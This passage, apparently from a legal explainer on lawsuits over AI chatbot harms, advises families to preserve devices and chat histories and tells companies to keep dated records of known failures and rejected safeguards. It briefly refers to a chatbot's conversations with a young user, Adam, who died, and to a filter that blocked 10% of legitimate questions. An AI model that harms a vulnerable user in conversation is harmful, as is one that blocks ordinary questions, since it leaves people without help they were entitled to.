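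Families need to act quickly as well. The Raines learned about Adam's conversations by searching his devices after his death. An expert advising a family should have someone copy the devices and export the chat history before anyone closes the account, because a defendant can object that screenshots of the worst messages lack context.

Company lawyers may worry about keeping a record of known failures and rejected safeguards because it can help the other side, especially if the company knew about a cheap fix and did nothing. But the company also needs that record if it has to justify its design. If the pharmacy rejected a stricter filter because it blocked 10% of legitimate questions, a dated test report showing this would be far more convincing than an executive's recollection three years later.
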